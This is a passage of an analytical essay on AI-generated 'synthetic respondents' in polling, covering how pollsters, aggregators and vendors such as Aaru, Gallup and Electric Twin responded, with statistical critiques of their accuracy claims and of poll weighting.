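Kudlow's complaint was mostly wrong, but he could make it only because the respondents had said how they voted and someone outside the polling companies could count them. Without a party breakdown from Heartland Forward, a sceptic could not have attempted the same check. Heartland Forward's sheet would also have been a better target for ZeroHedge than the Harris forecast. A left-leaning model could plausibly inflate the sheet's figure for support for more federal spending, whereas a line about trusting nurses has no obvious political slant.

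The argument is weak on motive, because a run of misses on one side is good evidence that something is wrong with the method but little evidence of what pollsters intended. Pollsters have a fairly strong interest in getting elections right, since elections are the one time everybody can check their work. Hidden choices would make cheating easier and honest mistakes harder to find.

Weatherby and Recht do not allege a plot. They write that modelling makes it possible to nudge polls, but they name no party or pollster that has done so. They want better ways of measuring what real people think, and they would object as much to a simulation that favoured Trump as to one that favoured Harris. ZeroHedge proposes no remedy, but its scorn for the polling industry is closer to Recht's opinion than Futurism's defence of ordinary polls is.

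Distrust of polls doesn't reliably turn people against AI either. In December 2024 the conservative site Townhall ran a column that reviewed the polls' misses on Trump and recommended an AI platform instead. The platform gauged opinion from what real people read and posted online, so it was not a silicon sample, but it appealed to the same frustration. The company Aaru had appealed to it too. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) introduced Aaru to readers of the news site Semafor two months before the election. It reported the founders' claim to have solved the problem of predicting elections, and contrasted this with most public polls' failure to foresee Trump's victory in 2016. The founders' best evidence was a Democratic primary in New York that June, in which their simulation had come within 371 votes of the result.

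## How pollsters and poll aggregators responded

Few pollsters answered Weatherby and Recht directly. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of 12 May 2026 links to the essay but does not discuss it. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin responded to the Axios story instead of the essay. Gallup later explained its experiments without mentioning Weatherby and Recht, who had cited its partnership as evidence of a wider trend.

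The research vendor Echo Group named the essay and agreed with it. Its *Public Opinion Requires the Public* (15 April 2026) credits Weatherby and Recht with "a simple point", that a result involving no people should not be presented as what the public thinks. This is the part of the essay that a research company can most easily accept. Echo Group grants that polling is expensive and misses many people, but it does not mention the essay's charge that pollsters already rely on simulation themselves.

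### The pollsters who refuse

Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center refused most plainly, saying that Pew interviews only real people and has tested simulated answers "for experimental learning only, not for reporting". In September, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly in one of these tests.

Kennedy's scientific objections are that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. Stereotyping and understated disagreement can have the same cause. If 70% of the people who fit some profile support a policy and 30% oppose it, a language model that always gives the most likely answer will answer "support" for all of them. It will be right about most of these people but will overestimate the group's support at 100%.

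Kennedy also objects on ethical grounds, because polls give the public a voice and show leaders what hardships people face and what they want done. Kennedy accepts that AI may in time imitate real answers more accurately, but this objection would still apply. Pew's refusal therefore does not depend on the error rates, though they currently support its case.

Much of the Q&A is about another danger, people using AI to fake answers to ordinary surveys. Kennedy imagines someone who runs five AI accounts on opt-in panels, which anyone can join. If each account completed 200 surveys a day at $1 each, the fraudster would make $30,000 a month. Pew picks its panellists at random from a list of home addresses, allows each of them one account, and pays an average of $11 per survey for fewer than two surveys a month, so the same fraud would earn about $22 a month. The comparison favours Pew, but it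 also makes human polls harder to distinguish from silicon samples, because an opt-in pollster could sincerely refuse to simulate anyone and still publish answers that a machine wrote.

Kennedy acknowledges that some recent election polls were badly off despite using random samples, because the pollsters weighted them improperly. This is the closest Kennedy comes to the essay's criticism of polling.

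Silver Bulletin interviewed two working pollsters who were at least as wary. Natalie Jackson, a vice president at the research firm GQR, thinks politics should stay away from synthetic sampling because a pollster's job is to represent the voice of the people. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, does not consider it research and compares it to asking a machine to tell you what you already believe. He had also heard that simulated voters in early experiments were not as racist, sexist or generally negative as real ones, which could matter a good deal to a campaign testing an attack advertisement. Hagner said any campaigns using the method were keeping very quiet about it, although a Democratic pollster would not necessarily hear what Republican campaigns were doing.

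Jackson had been making the case since June 2025, ten months before the essay, in a column that GQRR republished as *AI is coming for polling, too* (2025). Jackson's best example is the Arizonans who voted in 2024 for both Trump and Ruben Gallego, a Democratic Senate candidate who had almost nothing in common with Trump. When Jackson asked a developer of AI polls how the company's algorithm would predict such a vote, the developer answered only with a vague reference to the algorithm. One developer's poor answer proves little about the technology, but the question is a sensible one for any buyer to ask, because a model that works from party loyalty will tend to produce voters who are more consistent than real ones.

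Jackson also objects in the column that a company whose simulation draws on published polls is selling a product partly made from its competitors' work. Jackson calls this a substantial problem of business ethics, one that Weatherby and Recht do not seem to have raised. Jackson also expected simulated polls to spread in the 2026 midterms, especially in small districts, where pollsters may struggle to find enough people to interview but a simulator can create any number of respondents.

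In a comment added to the Silver Bulletin article, Nate Silver argued that original data becomes relatively more valuable as AI makes statistical inference cheaper, contrary to the usual sales pitch that cheap AI makes interviews unnecessary. His example is a young Black man who voted for Trump, a type of voter pollsters find very hard to reach. A model could reasonably estimate this voter's opinions from past elections and polls of similar people, as Silver's own election forecast does in a way, but it would miss a shift in opinion within the group. Silver would therefore have a campaign spend more on finding such voters, then hire analysts, perhaps assisted by AI, to work on data that the opposing campaign does not have.

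This advice suits a well-funded presidential campaign better than a state legislative candidate who cannot afford a poll. It also depends on the young men who finally agree to an interview being similar to those who don't. But it explains why a pollster might be enthusiastic about AI and still want more interviews.

Others in the industry took a similar position. The research organisation NORC stated its view in the title of *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. *How AI Can Help Fix Polling*, published in May in Campaigns & Elections, the trade magazine for political consultants, states that AI will never replace the gathering of human opinion, whatever "proponents of 'silicon sampling' may believe". On 3 November, the day of the midterms, the same magazine published *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, in which Greenwood (2026) conceded that synthetic respondents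 might offer some useful predictions.

### Why the aggregators leave simulated polls out

The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne decided to exclude from its averages any poll with AI-generated respondents, including polls that mix them with real people. Its reasoning is partly the principle that a poll asks people how they feel, and partly a statistical argument that doesn't depend on that principle.

Averaging works because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. Suppose ten polls each have a typical error of 3 points, and the errors are unrelated. The typical error of their average is 3 divided by the square root of 10, or a little under 1 point. Now suppose ten simulations all lean 3 points the same way because they use similar language models and similar background data. Their average is still wrong by 3 points. Most cases lie somewhere between. If the correlation between any two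 errors is *r*, the typical error of the average is

3 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/10),

which comes to about 2.7 points when *r* is 0.8. Adding more simulations would barely help.

Human polls also share errors, as they did when they underestimated Trump three times in a row, so simulations differ from them in degree. But aggregators can use many past elections to estimate how far pollsters tend to err together, and they have no comparable record for simulations.

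Sample size causes a second problem. Aggregators usually give a large poll more weight than a small one because chance affects it less. If a company submitted 50,000 synthetic respondents, the ordinary formula would give a margin of error of about 0.4 points, and an aggregator that weighted polls purely by size would count this one fifty times as heavily as a poll of 1,000 people. Yet FiftyPlusOne's models would have no way to measure how much information it contained. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, so the result can look steady and still be wrong. On this point, FiftyPlusOne cites a 2024 paper by Joshua Clinton and Jennifer Larson, who found that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced broad averages but varied its answers too little for statistical inference.

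Finally, simulations may draw on published polls. If aggregators included simulated results in their averages, and later simulations drew on those averages, the results could increasingly match each other while becoming less informative about the public. This loop is hypothetical for now, but it is a good reason to set the rule early.

FiftyPlusOne bans AI simulations but says in its policy that they are useful for many purposes and may soon emulate people very accurately. It also bans predictions based purely on statistical models. Silver Bulletin likewise excludes figures from multilevel regression and poststratification, which Recht cited as an example of how pollsters already rely on simulation. Both aggregators therefore apply their distinction between polls and models to some respectable methods as well as to AI simulations. They still accept ordinary weighted polls, though it is harder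 to say whether that is consistent with the distinction.

These critics are not entirely independent of one another. G. Elliott Morris appears to have written FiftyPlusOne's policy, whose author mentions having published a book in 2022 on how polls work. Morris also co-wrote Verasight's June report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), and hires Verasight to run polls. Morris has criticized traditional polling too, declaring it dead in September after a University of New Hampshire poll had put Chris Pappas 13 points ahead in a Senate primary that Pappas won by 32.

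### Gallup, Ipsos and the other firms trying it

Gallup has set out its limits more fully than the other established firms. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by company researchers Marlar and Ritter, describes a partnership with the start-up Simile. The article is undated, but Verasight wrote in its 2 June report that Gallup made the announcement "this month", so the article probably appeared some weeks after the essay.

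From autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews. Gallup and Simile built a digital twin of each person from the interview and from answers to ordinary survey questions. The twin uses the relevant parts of that material to predict how the person would answer a new question. A collection of twins that specialises in a topic is called an agent bank, and its combined answers are supposed to approximate those of a random sample.

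Gallup says it will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates or in place of direct measurement in its tracking research, and will never present them as human responses. But it sees them as useful for trying out questions before a real survey, testing reactions to something new, and modelling hard-to-reach groups.

The last of these uses is in tension with Silver's argument. Simulating hard-to-reach groups would save the most money, but Gallup would also have the fewest human answers to check those simulations against. Because the limits apply to publication, a client could in principle buy simulated findings that the public never sees, as long as Gallup labelled them honestly. Gallup may also expand the uses later if the evidence supports it.

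Marlar and Ritter offer little evidence so far. They report that simulated answers for the whole population came close enough to the human ones "to warrant continued exploration", particularly on subjects near those of the original interviews, but they give no error figures. They plan to test three things Gallup does not yet know: how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, how well the twins reproduce differences between subgroups, and how quickly the predictions become outdated without updates. The last test may be the most important for Gallup's ordinary business, because polls exist largely to catch changes in opinion.

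Gallup also acknowledges that the technology could erode public trust, one of Weatherby and Recht's main fears. Its researchers may have read the essay, but pollsters had plenty of other reasons to worry about trust that spring.

Simile's own publicity is less restrained. On its website, Simile presents the partnership under the heading "A nationally representative panel" and describes a simulation platform "anchored in" Gallup's panel. The heading fairly describes the people Gallup recruited, but a hurried client could easily apply it to the simulated twins too, whose answers may not be representative. Gallup insists that human and simulated responses are not interchangeable, and Simile's heading would be better if it made that equally clear.

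Ipsos started earlier and has been less specific. Daily Research News Online's *Ipsos and Stanford to Develop Synthetic Data 'Twins'* (2025) dates the company's partnership with Stanford's Politics and Social Change Lab to August 2025, eight months before the essay. The partners planned to build digital twins from KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's panel of real respondents, first in the United States and then elsewhere. Ben Page, then Ipsos's chief executive, said in the announcement that the insights would be faster, cheaper, and "most importantly, safe and reliable". Robb Willer, the lab's director, promised to address the risks and limitations responsibly. Ipsos did not say in the announcement whether it would ever publish a simulated result as public opinion, and no Ipsos reply to the essay was known by December 2026.

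Ipsos has since taken an interest in synthetic boosts, in which a researcher adds simulated people to a group that has too few real ones. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a paper on how statistically useful these boosts are.

Qualtrics is in a different position because it sells survey software, so its clients will decide much of what reaches the public. Some of them could use its combined panels to produce the kind of mixed poll that FiftyPlusOne refuses to collect.

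YouGov went furthest in admitting the limits of a product it sells. Parallax, which it built with a company called OriginalVoices, creates simulated twins of YouGov's panel members and then has real members check the results. YouGov warns that simulated answers "cannot reliably track shifts in public opinion" and "cannot be assigned a margin of error", and that they risk misleading people if used alone. Kennedy and Silver would probably agree with much of that. The warning is correct, though YouGov also has a commercial reason to give it, because it encourages customers to pay for the panel.

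### 373 people and 114 agents

The Public Sentiment Institute included simulated respondents in a published poll, which Gallup promises not to do. Of the poll's 487 respondents, 114 were simulated, or 23% if each counted as much as a person.

Suppose 50% of the people and 60% of the agents approve of something. The topline is then 0.77 × 50 plus 0.23 × 60, or 52.3%, which is 2.3 points higher than the figure for people alone. On a close question, this could turn a tie into a lead. The shift would be hard to spot because it is smaller than the margin of error for a poll of this size.

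The blend can also make the poll look more precise than it is. By the rough formula, 373 people give a margin of error of 5.2 points, while 487 would give 4.5. A pollster who reported 4.5 would be counting 114 interviews that never took place.

There are better ways to combine real and simulated answers. Princeton researcher Manoel Horta Ribeiro told the New Statesman that a well-established framework exists for strengthening surveys with synthetic respondents. In one such method, the pollster also simulates the people who were actually interviewed. If the simulation gives 60% approval for those 373 people and their real answers gave 50%, the pollster subtracts 10 points from the approval rate for the other simulated respondents. This corrects the model's error if the people interviewed are representative.

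The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Let *r* be the correlation between a person's simulated answer and their real one. Under the best weighting, 114 extra simulated people multiply the margin of error by

√(1 − *r*² × 114/487).

With a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error falls from 5.2 points to about 5.0. Reducing it to 4.5 would require the model to predict every answer perfectly. A practically unlimited supply of agents with a correlation of 0.5 would help more, adding the equivalent of about 124 interviews. That is a real saving, but calling it "magic" seems a slight overstatement.

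It is unclear whether the Public Sentiment Institute made any such correction. According to Silver Bulletin, even Ben Warner, who co-founded the simulation company Electric Twin, did not think the approach was particularly defensible. Silver Bulletin would have excluded the poll from its averages anyway because it classifies the institute as an amateur firm.

FiftyPlusOne's rule also throws out the 373 real interviews, which seems a little wasteful. A pollster experimenting with agents could avoid this by publishing the human result separately, so that an aggregator could use it and ignore the agents. The rule as written has no exception for this, but one would be reasonable.

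### The article in Nature

Academic survey researchers have mostly taken a position between Kennedy's refusal and the sellers' enthusiasm. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI*, a May 2026 preprint, is one exception. Its abstract warns of "epistemic collapse" if AI-generated responses replace human voices, though it also says AI could enrich the field.

The most prominent academic contribution is *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature. A summary in the researcher Fabio Giglietto's online reading notes, apparently machine-written, describes it as an argumentative essay without new data. According to that summary, the paper treats the replacement of human respondents as a genuine risk but notes that survey research has adapted to new technology before. It presents generative AI as unusual because it has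 arrived so quickly and affects every stage of a survey. Four of its authors also co-wrote *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research* (Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues, 2025), which covers similar ground.

The author list may help explain the moderate tone. It includes a J. D. Clinton, presumably the Joshua Clinton whose criticism of simulated data FiftyPlusOne cited, and a J. Marlar, presumably the Jenny Marlar who is testing Simile's twins at Gallup.

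## How companies that sell synthetic respondents responded

No direct reply to Weatherby and Recht from Aaru, Simile or Electric Twin was known as of December 2026. Aaru had the most reason to answer, because Weatherby and Recht opened the essay by saying that the company's findings were made up. Aaru's case for its work appears in interviews, a client's fact sheet and a report with the consulting firm EY, and much of that material is older than the essay. Ben Warner of Electric Twin defended simulation in the article that Silver Bulletin published within a week of the essay, but he was answering questions about the method in general. Simile's founder spoke to The New York Times in July for a report that does not mention the essay.

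Echo Group named the essay in a post on 15 April and agreed with it. The company calls public opinion without people "a hallucination", though it allows that simulations may have a place. It would rather use AI to hear from real people, who now tell chatbots about doubts they might never share in a focus group. Those conversations could be a rich source, but people who confide in chatbots aren't a random sample, and the company doesn't explain in the post how researchers would get access to what they say. It also doesn't describe any synthetic product of its own there, so it probably had little to lose by agreeing with the essay.

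### Speed, cost and people who lie

Aaru's safest claim is that simulation is fast and cheap. In September 2024, Albergotti reported that an Aaru poll usually drew on about 5,000 AI respondents, took 30 to 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a human survey. Silver Bulletin calls these advantages undeniable, and Weatherby and Recht also concede them.

The speed of simulated polls may not always be useful. KAConsulting's human poll for Heartland Forward took only five days, and a maternal-health campaign planned over five years could presumably wait that long. Speed matters more during a sudden event, but then the answer is very hard to check. When a gunman shot Donald Trump in July 2024, a large share of Aaru's agents switched to Trump at once, and many switched back within hours as news about the gunman came out. Real voters may have done the same, but a pollster would have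 struggled to interview enough of them in those hours to find out.

In the sheet it published in March 2026, about three weeks before the essay, Heartland Forward also calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate". The sheet's claims about tired respondents and interviewers are true in a limited sense, since a simulated person doesn't get bored during a long survey and has no interviewer to please. But online polls generally have no interviewer either, and language models are trained on text by people who may have been bored, polite or showing off when they wrote it. The claim that the method avoids bias is wrong, and Silver Bulletin calls it preposterous.

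In June, Ned Koh, one of Aaru's founders, made a better version of the argument, which Roytburg (2026) reported for Fortune in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*. Koh said that "people lie", for instance about how much they drink. He argued that competitors who train their agents on surveys copy those lies, whereas Aaru trains on what people do, such as how they vote and what they buy.

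Purchase records are a good way to answer questions about what people buy, at least when they don't pay in cash. They are much less help with the line in Axios, because what people buy doesn't show whether they trust nurses. Koh's argument therefore supports Aaru's work for drinks companies better than its work for Heartland Forward. Using purchase records also leaves the language model's own biases in place. Roytburg cites a Cornell-led study in which thousands of bot respondents portrayed marginalised groups as outsiders would see them, and notes that Koh did not disclose how Aaru reduces partisan bias.

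Aaru's maternal-health figures look plausible beside the later human poll. Aaru estimated support for federal funding and for paid leave at about 79%, and Axios reported that 13 of the 15 proposals in KAConsulting's poll had at least 80% support. This is a weak check because the questions and populations differed and few people object to helping mothers.

Heartland Forward had also hired Aaru in August 2024, for a poll about AI in nine states. Albergotti noted that news outlets glossed over the method, so Axios was not the first to miss it.

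### The Latimer–Bowman primary

Aaru's best-known evidence that it can beat the polls is its prediction for a June 2024 Democratic congressional primary in New York, in which George Latimer beat the incumbent, Jamaal Bowman, by 58.7% to 41.3%. Aaru came within 371 votes, according to Albergotti. Roughly 80,000 people voted, so the error was about half a percentage point.

The race was not especially hard to call. The survey in Emerson College Polling's *Democratic primary voters align more with Latimer on Israel-Hamas war* (2024) ran from 6 to 8 June. The Rye Record's *Latimer Leads Bowman by Large Margin Ahead of Primary* gives the result as 48% for Latimer and 31% for Bowman, with 21% undecided. Latimer led the poll by 17 points and won by 17.4. If the undecided voters had split in the same proportions as the rest, the poll would have put Latimer on 60.8%, about two points too high, so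 Aaru still did better on that measure. But Aaru's agents gather information from the internet, where the poll had been available since 11 June, so they may well have read it.

Some of Aaru's precision must also be luck. Even a perfectly random sample of 5,000 actual voters would have come within 371 votes of the result only about half the time.

A company can also choose which result to show reporters. Suppose it simulates ten races with unrelated errors and a standard deviation of 3 points, a respectable but ordinary level of accuracy. It would still have about a three-in-four chance of getting at least one race right to within half a point. Albergotti's article came out three months after the vote and does not cite a forecast that Aaru published beforehand. Without a full list of the races Aaru simulated, outsiders can't tell whether its result reflects skill or selective reporting.

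Koh's newer example has the same problem, and its numbers are muddled. According to Roytburg, Aaru simulated the nearly 2 million people who voted in New York City's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. But FairVote's *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* puts turnout in the Democratic primary at just over one million. Two million is closer to turnout in the November general election, so someone may have confused the two elections. The primary also used ranked-choice voting, in which officials transfer votes between candidates over several rounds, so "within 2,000 votes" could refer to any of several counts.

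### A margin of error that the seller can choose

Aaru narrowly forecast a win for Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election. In Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), published the day after Trump's victory, Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink said AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling. He said the forecast was within the margin of error, because "53-47 is not significantly different from 48-52".

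If those numbers are vote shares, they are five points apart. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 points for 5,000 respondents, so the forecast missed by more than three times its margin. With 400 simulated voters, the margin would have been 5 points, and the same forecast would have just fallen within it. Aaru could therefore have made the forecast count as a success by simulating fewer voters. A human pollster who interviewed fewer people would also get a wider margin, but would know less about the electorate and would tend to miss by more.

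Fink more likely meant the two candidates' chances of winning, since he compared the race to a coin flip. In that case, a poll's margin of error does not apply, because it describes a share of people in a sample.

*Why Synthetic Survey Data Isn't Real Data*, from the survey-software company Sawtooth Software, reports a related objection from a researcher named Chapman. One could in principle list the world's 8.3 billion people and sample them at random, but there is no equivalent list of a language model's answers, however many times someone prompts it.

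A record of past errors would be an honest substitute. If Aaru had published forecasts of fifty elections in advance and had typically missed by 4 points, a buyer could allow for a 4-point error in the next forecast, regardless of the number of agents. Silver Bulletin wrote in April that if Aaru has examples of its method outperforming the polls, it has not made them public.

### The test with EY

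In his boldest claim, Koh told CNBC that Aaru can predict customers' behaviour more accurately than a company that talks to them directly. He also called the technology "magic". Silver Bulletin quoted the claim shortly afterwards, in April 2026. The most detailed evidence comes from a test that Aaru ran with EY and both companies publicised in October 2025, six months before the essay.

EY's *How AI simulation accelerates growth in wealth and asset management* describes how Aaru took a day to recreate a survey of 3,600 affluent investors in more than 30 markets. The original fieldwork had taken six months. On its website, Aaru dates the test to August 2025 and says it did not see the survey's results until its simulation was complete. But EY (2025) had already announced some findings in a press release that May, including that half of investors felt underprepared for the transfer of wealth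 between generations. Even if Aaru's staff saw none of the results, its agents could have found these figures if they had web access.

The "median correlation of 90%" that EY advertises is a Spearman correlation, according to Aaru's page. It compares only the order of the answers, so it doesn't mean 90% accuracy. If investors split 50%, 30% and 20% between three options and the simulation splits them 80%, 15% and 5%, the correlation is a perfect 1 because the order is the same. The average gap between the survey and the simulation was 7.1 percentage points per question, whereas two random samples of 3,600 people would usually differ by about one point or less.

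Aaru and EY argue that where the two diverged, the simulation was closer to real behaviour. They give two examples:

| | Survey | Simulation | Real behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs who keep their parents' financial adviser | 82% | 43% | 20–30% |
| Investors with a single financial provider | 69% prefer it | 37% prefer it | 33% have it |

The example about heirs is fairly persuasive, because the survey was off by more than 50 points and the simulation by less than half that. Still, the simulation's figure of 43% is much too high. EY took the real figure from industry studies, and a language model may have learned from those studies or from articles about them.

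The other example compares what investors prefer with what they do. Someone can prefer a single provider and still have two, perhaps because moving a pension is a nuisance. If 69% of investors really prefer one provider, the survey was right and the simulation was off by 32 points.

A seller that tests its simulation against a survey while also claiming that surveys are wrong can count a match as success and blame a mismatch on people lying. An outside benchmark can show which is right, but EY offers one for only these two examples, in a study that matched 53 questions. Silver Bulletin said the report read more like an advertisement and pointed out that nobody had made a prediction in advance. EY also has a stake in the answer, since its article ends by inviting readers to contact its AI simulation team.

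Koh says that Aaru tells businesses in its sales pitch, "Do not trust our model". The businesses then give Aaru an old survey to rerun without seeing the original results. This is a sensible way for a client to try the product, but it would support Aaru's public claims better if the company published all the results from these tests, including the bad ones.

### What Simile means by accurate

Mihika Kapoor, Simile's head of product, says the company's responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a Malaysian reprint of the July New York Times report, gives this range but does not explain how Simile calculates it.

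The 85% figure may come from the Stanford project that built digital twins from interviews, which Simile's founder, Joon Sung Park, worked on. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is a reasonable standard, since nobody should expect a twin to be more consistent than the original, but it means the twins matched fewer than 85% of people's answers. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, for example, the twins match them 68% of the time.

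Simile charges partly by the number of agents. "The larger the panel, the higher the price", Park told the Times. Larger human panels cost more because each extra person has to be found and paid. Charging more for extra twins makes sense only if each one is based on a different person's data. Otherwise, as FiftyPlusOne pointed out, the larger panel reveals nothing more about the public. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study why patients don't take their medicine. The Star describes them as twins of real people but does not say how much Simile knew about each person. CVS's investment arm owns part of Simile, so CVS is not a fully independent customer.

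In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Park argues that leading AI models keep improving at problems with right answers but not at behaving like actual people, and that simulating a society takes a fundamentally different kind of model. If so, sellers can't count on ordinary AI progress to make simulated polls accurate, and it would be unfair to judge Simile by tests on ordinary chatbots.

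### Electric Twin's narrower case

Silver Bulletin asked Warner, a former chief adviser on digital and data at 10 Downing Street, about the poor results in academic papers. Warner replied that academics' failure to make the method work does not show that a company with more time and money would also fail.

This argument is logically sound, and *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, by the research consultancy Naxion, gives it some support. Naxion argues that most independent tests use respondents that the testers created themselves with a general-purpose language model, and that such respondents are almost bound to do badly. But it blames this partly on the sellers, who rarely let outsiders test their products, and it does not assume that the best commercial systems are much better.

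Warner's main technical claim is that Electric Twin gains accuracy by averaging predictions from different models and prompts. Suppose 60% of retired teachers in a town would pay more for green electricity, and four predictions for such a teacher put the chance at 80%, 50%, 70% and 60%. The errors are 20, −10, 10 and 0 points, but the average prediction is 65%, which is off by only 5 points.

The gain comes entirely from the disagreement between the predictions. Their squared errors average 150, while the squared error of the combined prediction is 25. The difference, 125, is the variance of the four predictions. If all four had been 75%, averaging would not have reduced the error, and models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake. Averaging should also reduce the stereotyping that Courtney Kennedy of Pew objects to, because a system that keeps the 65% can account for the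 teachers who would refuse.

Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which Electric Twin reproduced survey results more accurately than the method from a recent academic paper. Silver Bulletin was somewhat sympathetic because it has a low opinion of academics' election forecasts. But the comparison is unpublished, and beating one academic method is a modest achievement if most are as weak as Warner suggests.

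Electric Twin publishes an accuracy score, which its competitor neuroflash reports as 95.5% in a test on 11,000 personas. The score is 100 minus the average error, so the results were off by 4.5 points on average. That is decent, but even uninformed guesses can score high on this scale. If the true share of people answering yes to a set of yes-or-no questions is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, someone who guesses 50% every time will score 87.5%.

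In July 2026, Warner and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics released a larger comparison. According to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, they surveyed 7,755 people through seven online sampling services and put the same questions to Electric Twin's simulation. On most questions, the simulated results fell within the range of the human ones. However, voting estimates differed by 10 to 20 points between human samples. If one service put a party's support at 20% and another at 40%, any simulated estimate between those figures would fall within the human range.

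The seven services included online panels, paid task workers and people recruited through Facebook and Instagram, so the study compared the simulation with low-cost human samples. That comparison is fair for a client who would otherwise buy one of those samples, but it provides little evidence of how the simulation would compare with a careful random sample. Warner credited the study with "independent oversight", which somewhat overstates its independence. CMOtech UK, a news site for marketers, reports that the authors registered their plans in advance, but also that Electric Twin paid for the study and both authors hold shares in the company.

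Warner claims less for simulation than Aaru's founders do. Fink predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. Warner compares research methods to a toolbox that has always held a hammer and a screwdriver and now also has a saw, which nobody should use to drive in nails. He said other data would "probably" not predict a person's vote better than asking that person, though he thought his system would be useful for modelling turnout.

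Most of the clients Aaru now talks about are businesses, which can eventually compare a prediction with sales. They include McDonald's and the sparkling-water company Spindrift, which launched a still tea after working with Aaru. But on 14 April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans were using Aaru to poll simulated voters about candidates, which is close to the one question Warner would rather ask voters themselves.

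## Whether weighted polls differ in kind from simulated ones

A company accused of selling the output of a model can reply that ordinary pollsters do the same. Aaru hinted at this in the sheet for Heartland Forward, where, as Silver Bulletin noticed, it mentions how much a pollster's choices affect a poll. Weatherby and Recht unintentionally strengthen the reply by writing that pollsters already depend on simulation. Silver Bulletin answers that a poll collects new information about what people think, whereas a simulation only predicts what a poll would find. Separating what respondents contribute to a poll's result from what the pollster contributes helps in judging between these views.

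### A weighting example

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about a policy, and 800 of them turn out to be Republicans and 200 Democrats. If 30% of the Republicans and 70% of the Democrats support the policy, then 240 Republicans and 140 Democrats are in favour, and the raw result is 38%.

The pollster believes the two parties are equally large in the population, so each Republican counts as 0.625 of a person and each Democrat as 2.5. The supporters now count as 150 Republicans and 350 Democrats, and the weighted result is 50%. The figure rose by 12 points because of the pollster's belief about the parties' sizes, without anyone changing an answer. Weatherby and Recht use a sample with the same lopsided split to make readers uneasy, and that unease is justified.

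But the pollster's influence has limits. If Republicans actually make up 52% of the population, the correct figure is 49.2%, so a small error in the assumed party split barely changes the result. Even a very wrong assumption could not push the result below 30% or above 70%, because those two figures come from the respondents. And if Republican support rose to 40% in the next poll, the result would rise to 55% with the same weights.

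In a silicon sample, the language model supplies the 30% and the 70% too. The company still has to decide how many Republicans and Democrats to simulate, so it faces the same problem as the pollster. *Interviewing your laptop* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, points out that even if a chatbot could imitate every sort of voter perfectly, someone would need to know how many voters of each sort there are, and a haphazard collection of text from the internet doesn't contain that information. A simulated poll therefore needs the assumption about group sizes that critics of weighting dislike, and a second assumption about how each group would answer.

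### Five results from one Florida poll

Nate Cohn's experiment of September 2016 shows how much competent pollsters can differ over the first assumption. Cohn sent four outside teams the raw answers of 867 people in Florida, and asked them to estimate Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump. The statistician Andrew Gelman belonged to one of the teams and listed the results on his blog, in *Trump +1 in Florida* (Gelman, 2016):

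| Analysts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton ahead by 4 |
| Franklin | Clinton ahead by 3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton ahead by 1 |
| The Times and Siena College, who ran the poll | Clinton ahead by 1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump ahead by 1 |

Gelman's team got a different result mainly because it adjusted for party registration. The sample had a larger share of registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters, so the team gave their responses less weight. This is the same adjustment as in the example above, with the parties reversed.

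As Gelman pointed out, the five-point spread is smaller than it sounds. It is a spread in the gap between the candidates, which changes by two points when one voter in a hundred moves from Clinton to Trump. Each candidate's share varied by only about 2.5 points from the lowest estimate to the highest, while the usual formula gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for 867 people. Recht cites the experiment as evidence that different models can push an estimate far outside the margin of error, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The spread is still a problem. All five groups used the same answers, so chance in who was interviewed explains none of it. It therefore comes on top of the margin of error, and readers of a single poll never see it.

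After the election, Scientific American wrote that the teams in this exercise had to "predict the outcome", and stressed that they had found different winners. Gelman says they were estimating support at the time of the poll. Trump won Florida by a little over one point, which makes the estimate from Gelman's team look good, but even a perfect poll in September need not match the vote in November.

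A reader of Gelman's blog wondered whether pollsters were putting a thumb on the scale against Trump. Gelman replied that the metaphor doesn't quite work, because "there's typically no reasonable unadjusted number". Even someone who published the raw 38% from the earlier example as the country's opinion would be assuming that four-fifths of the country is Republican.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

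Gelman's team used multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP, or "Mister P"). Gelman and Little first proposed it in 1997, according to *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023). Political scientists mostly use it to estimate opinion in places too small for a national survey to cover properly, such as a single state or constituency. As Marbach describes in *Bounding MrP* (2026), the researcher first fits a statistical model to a survey's answers, then averages the model's predictions for each demographic group, weighting each group by its share of the area's population, usually taken from the census.

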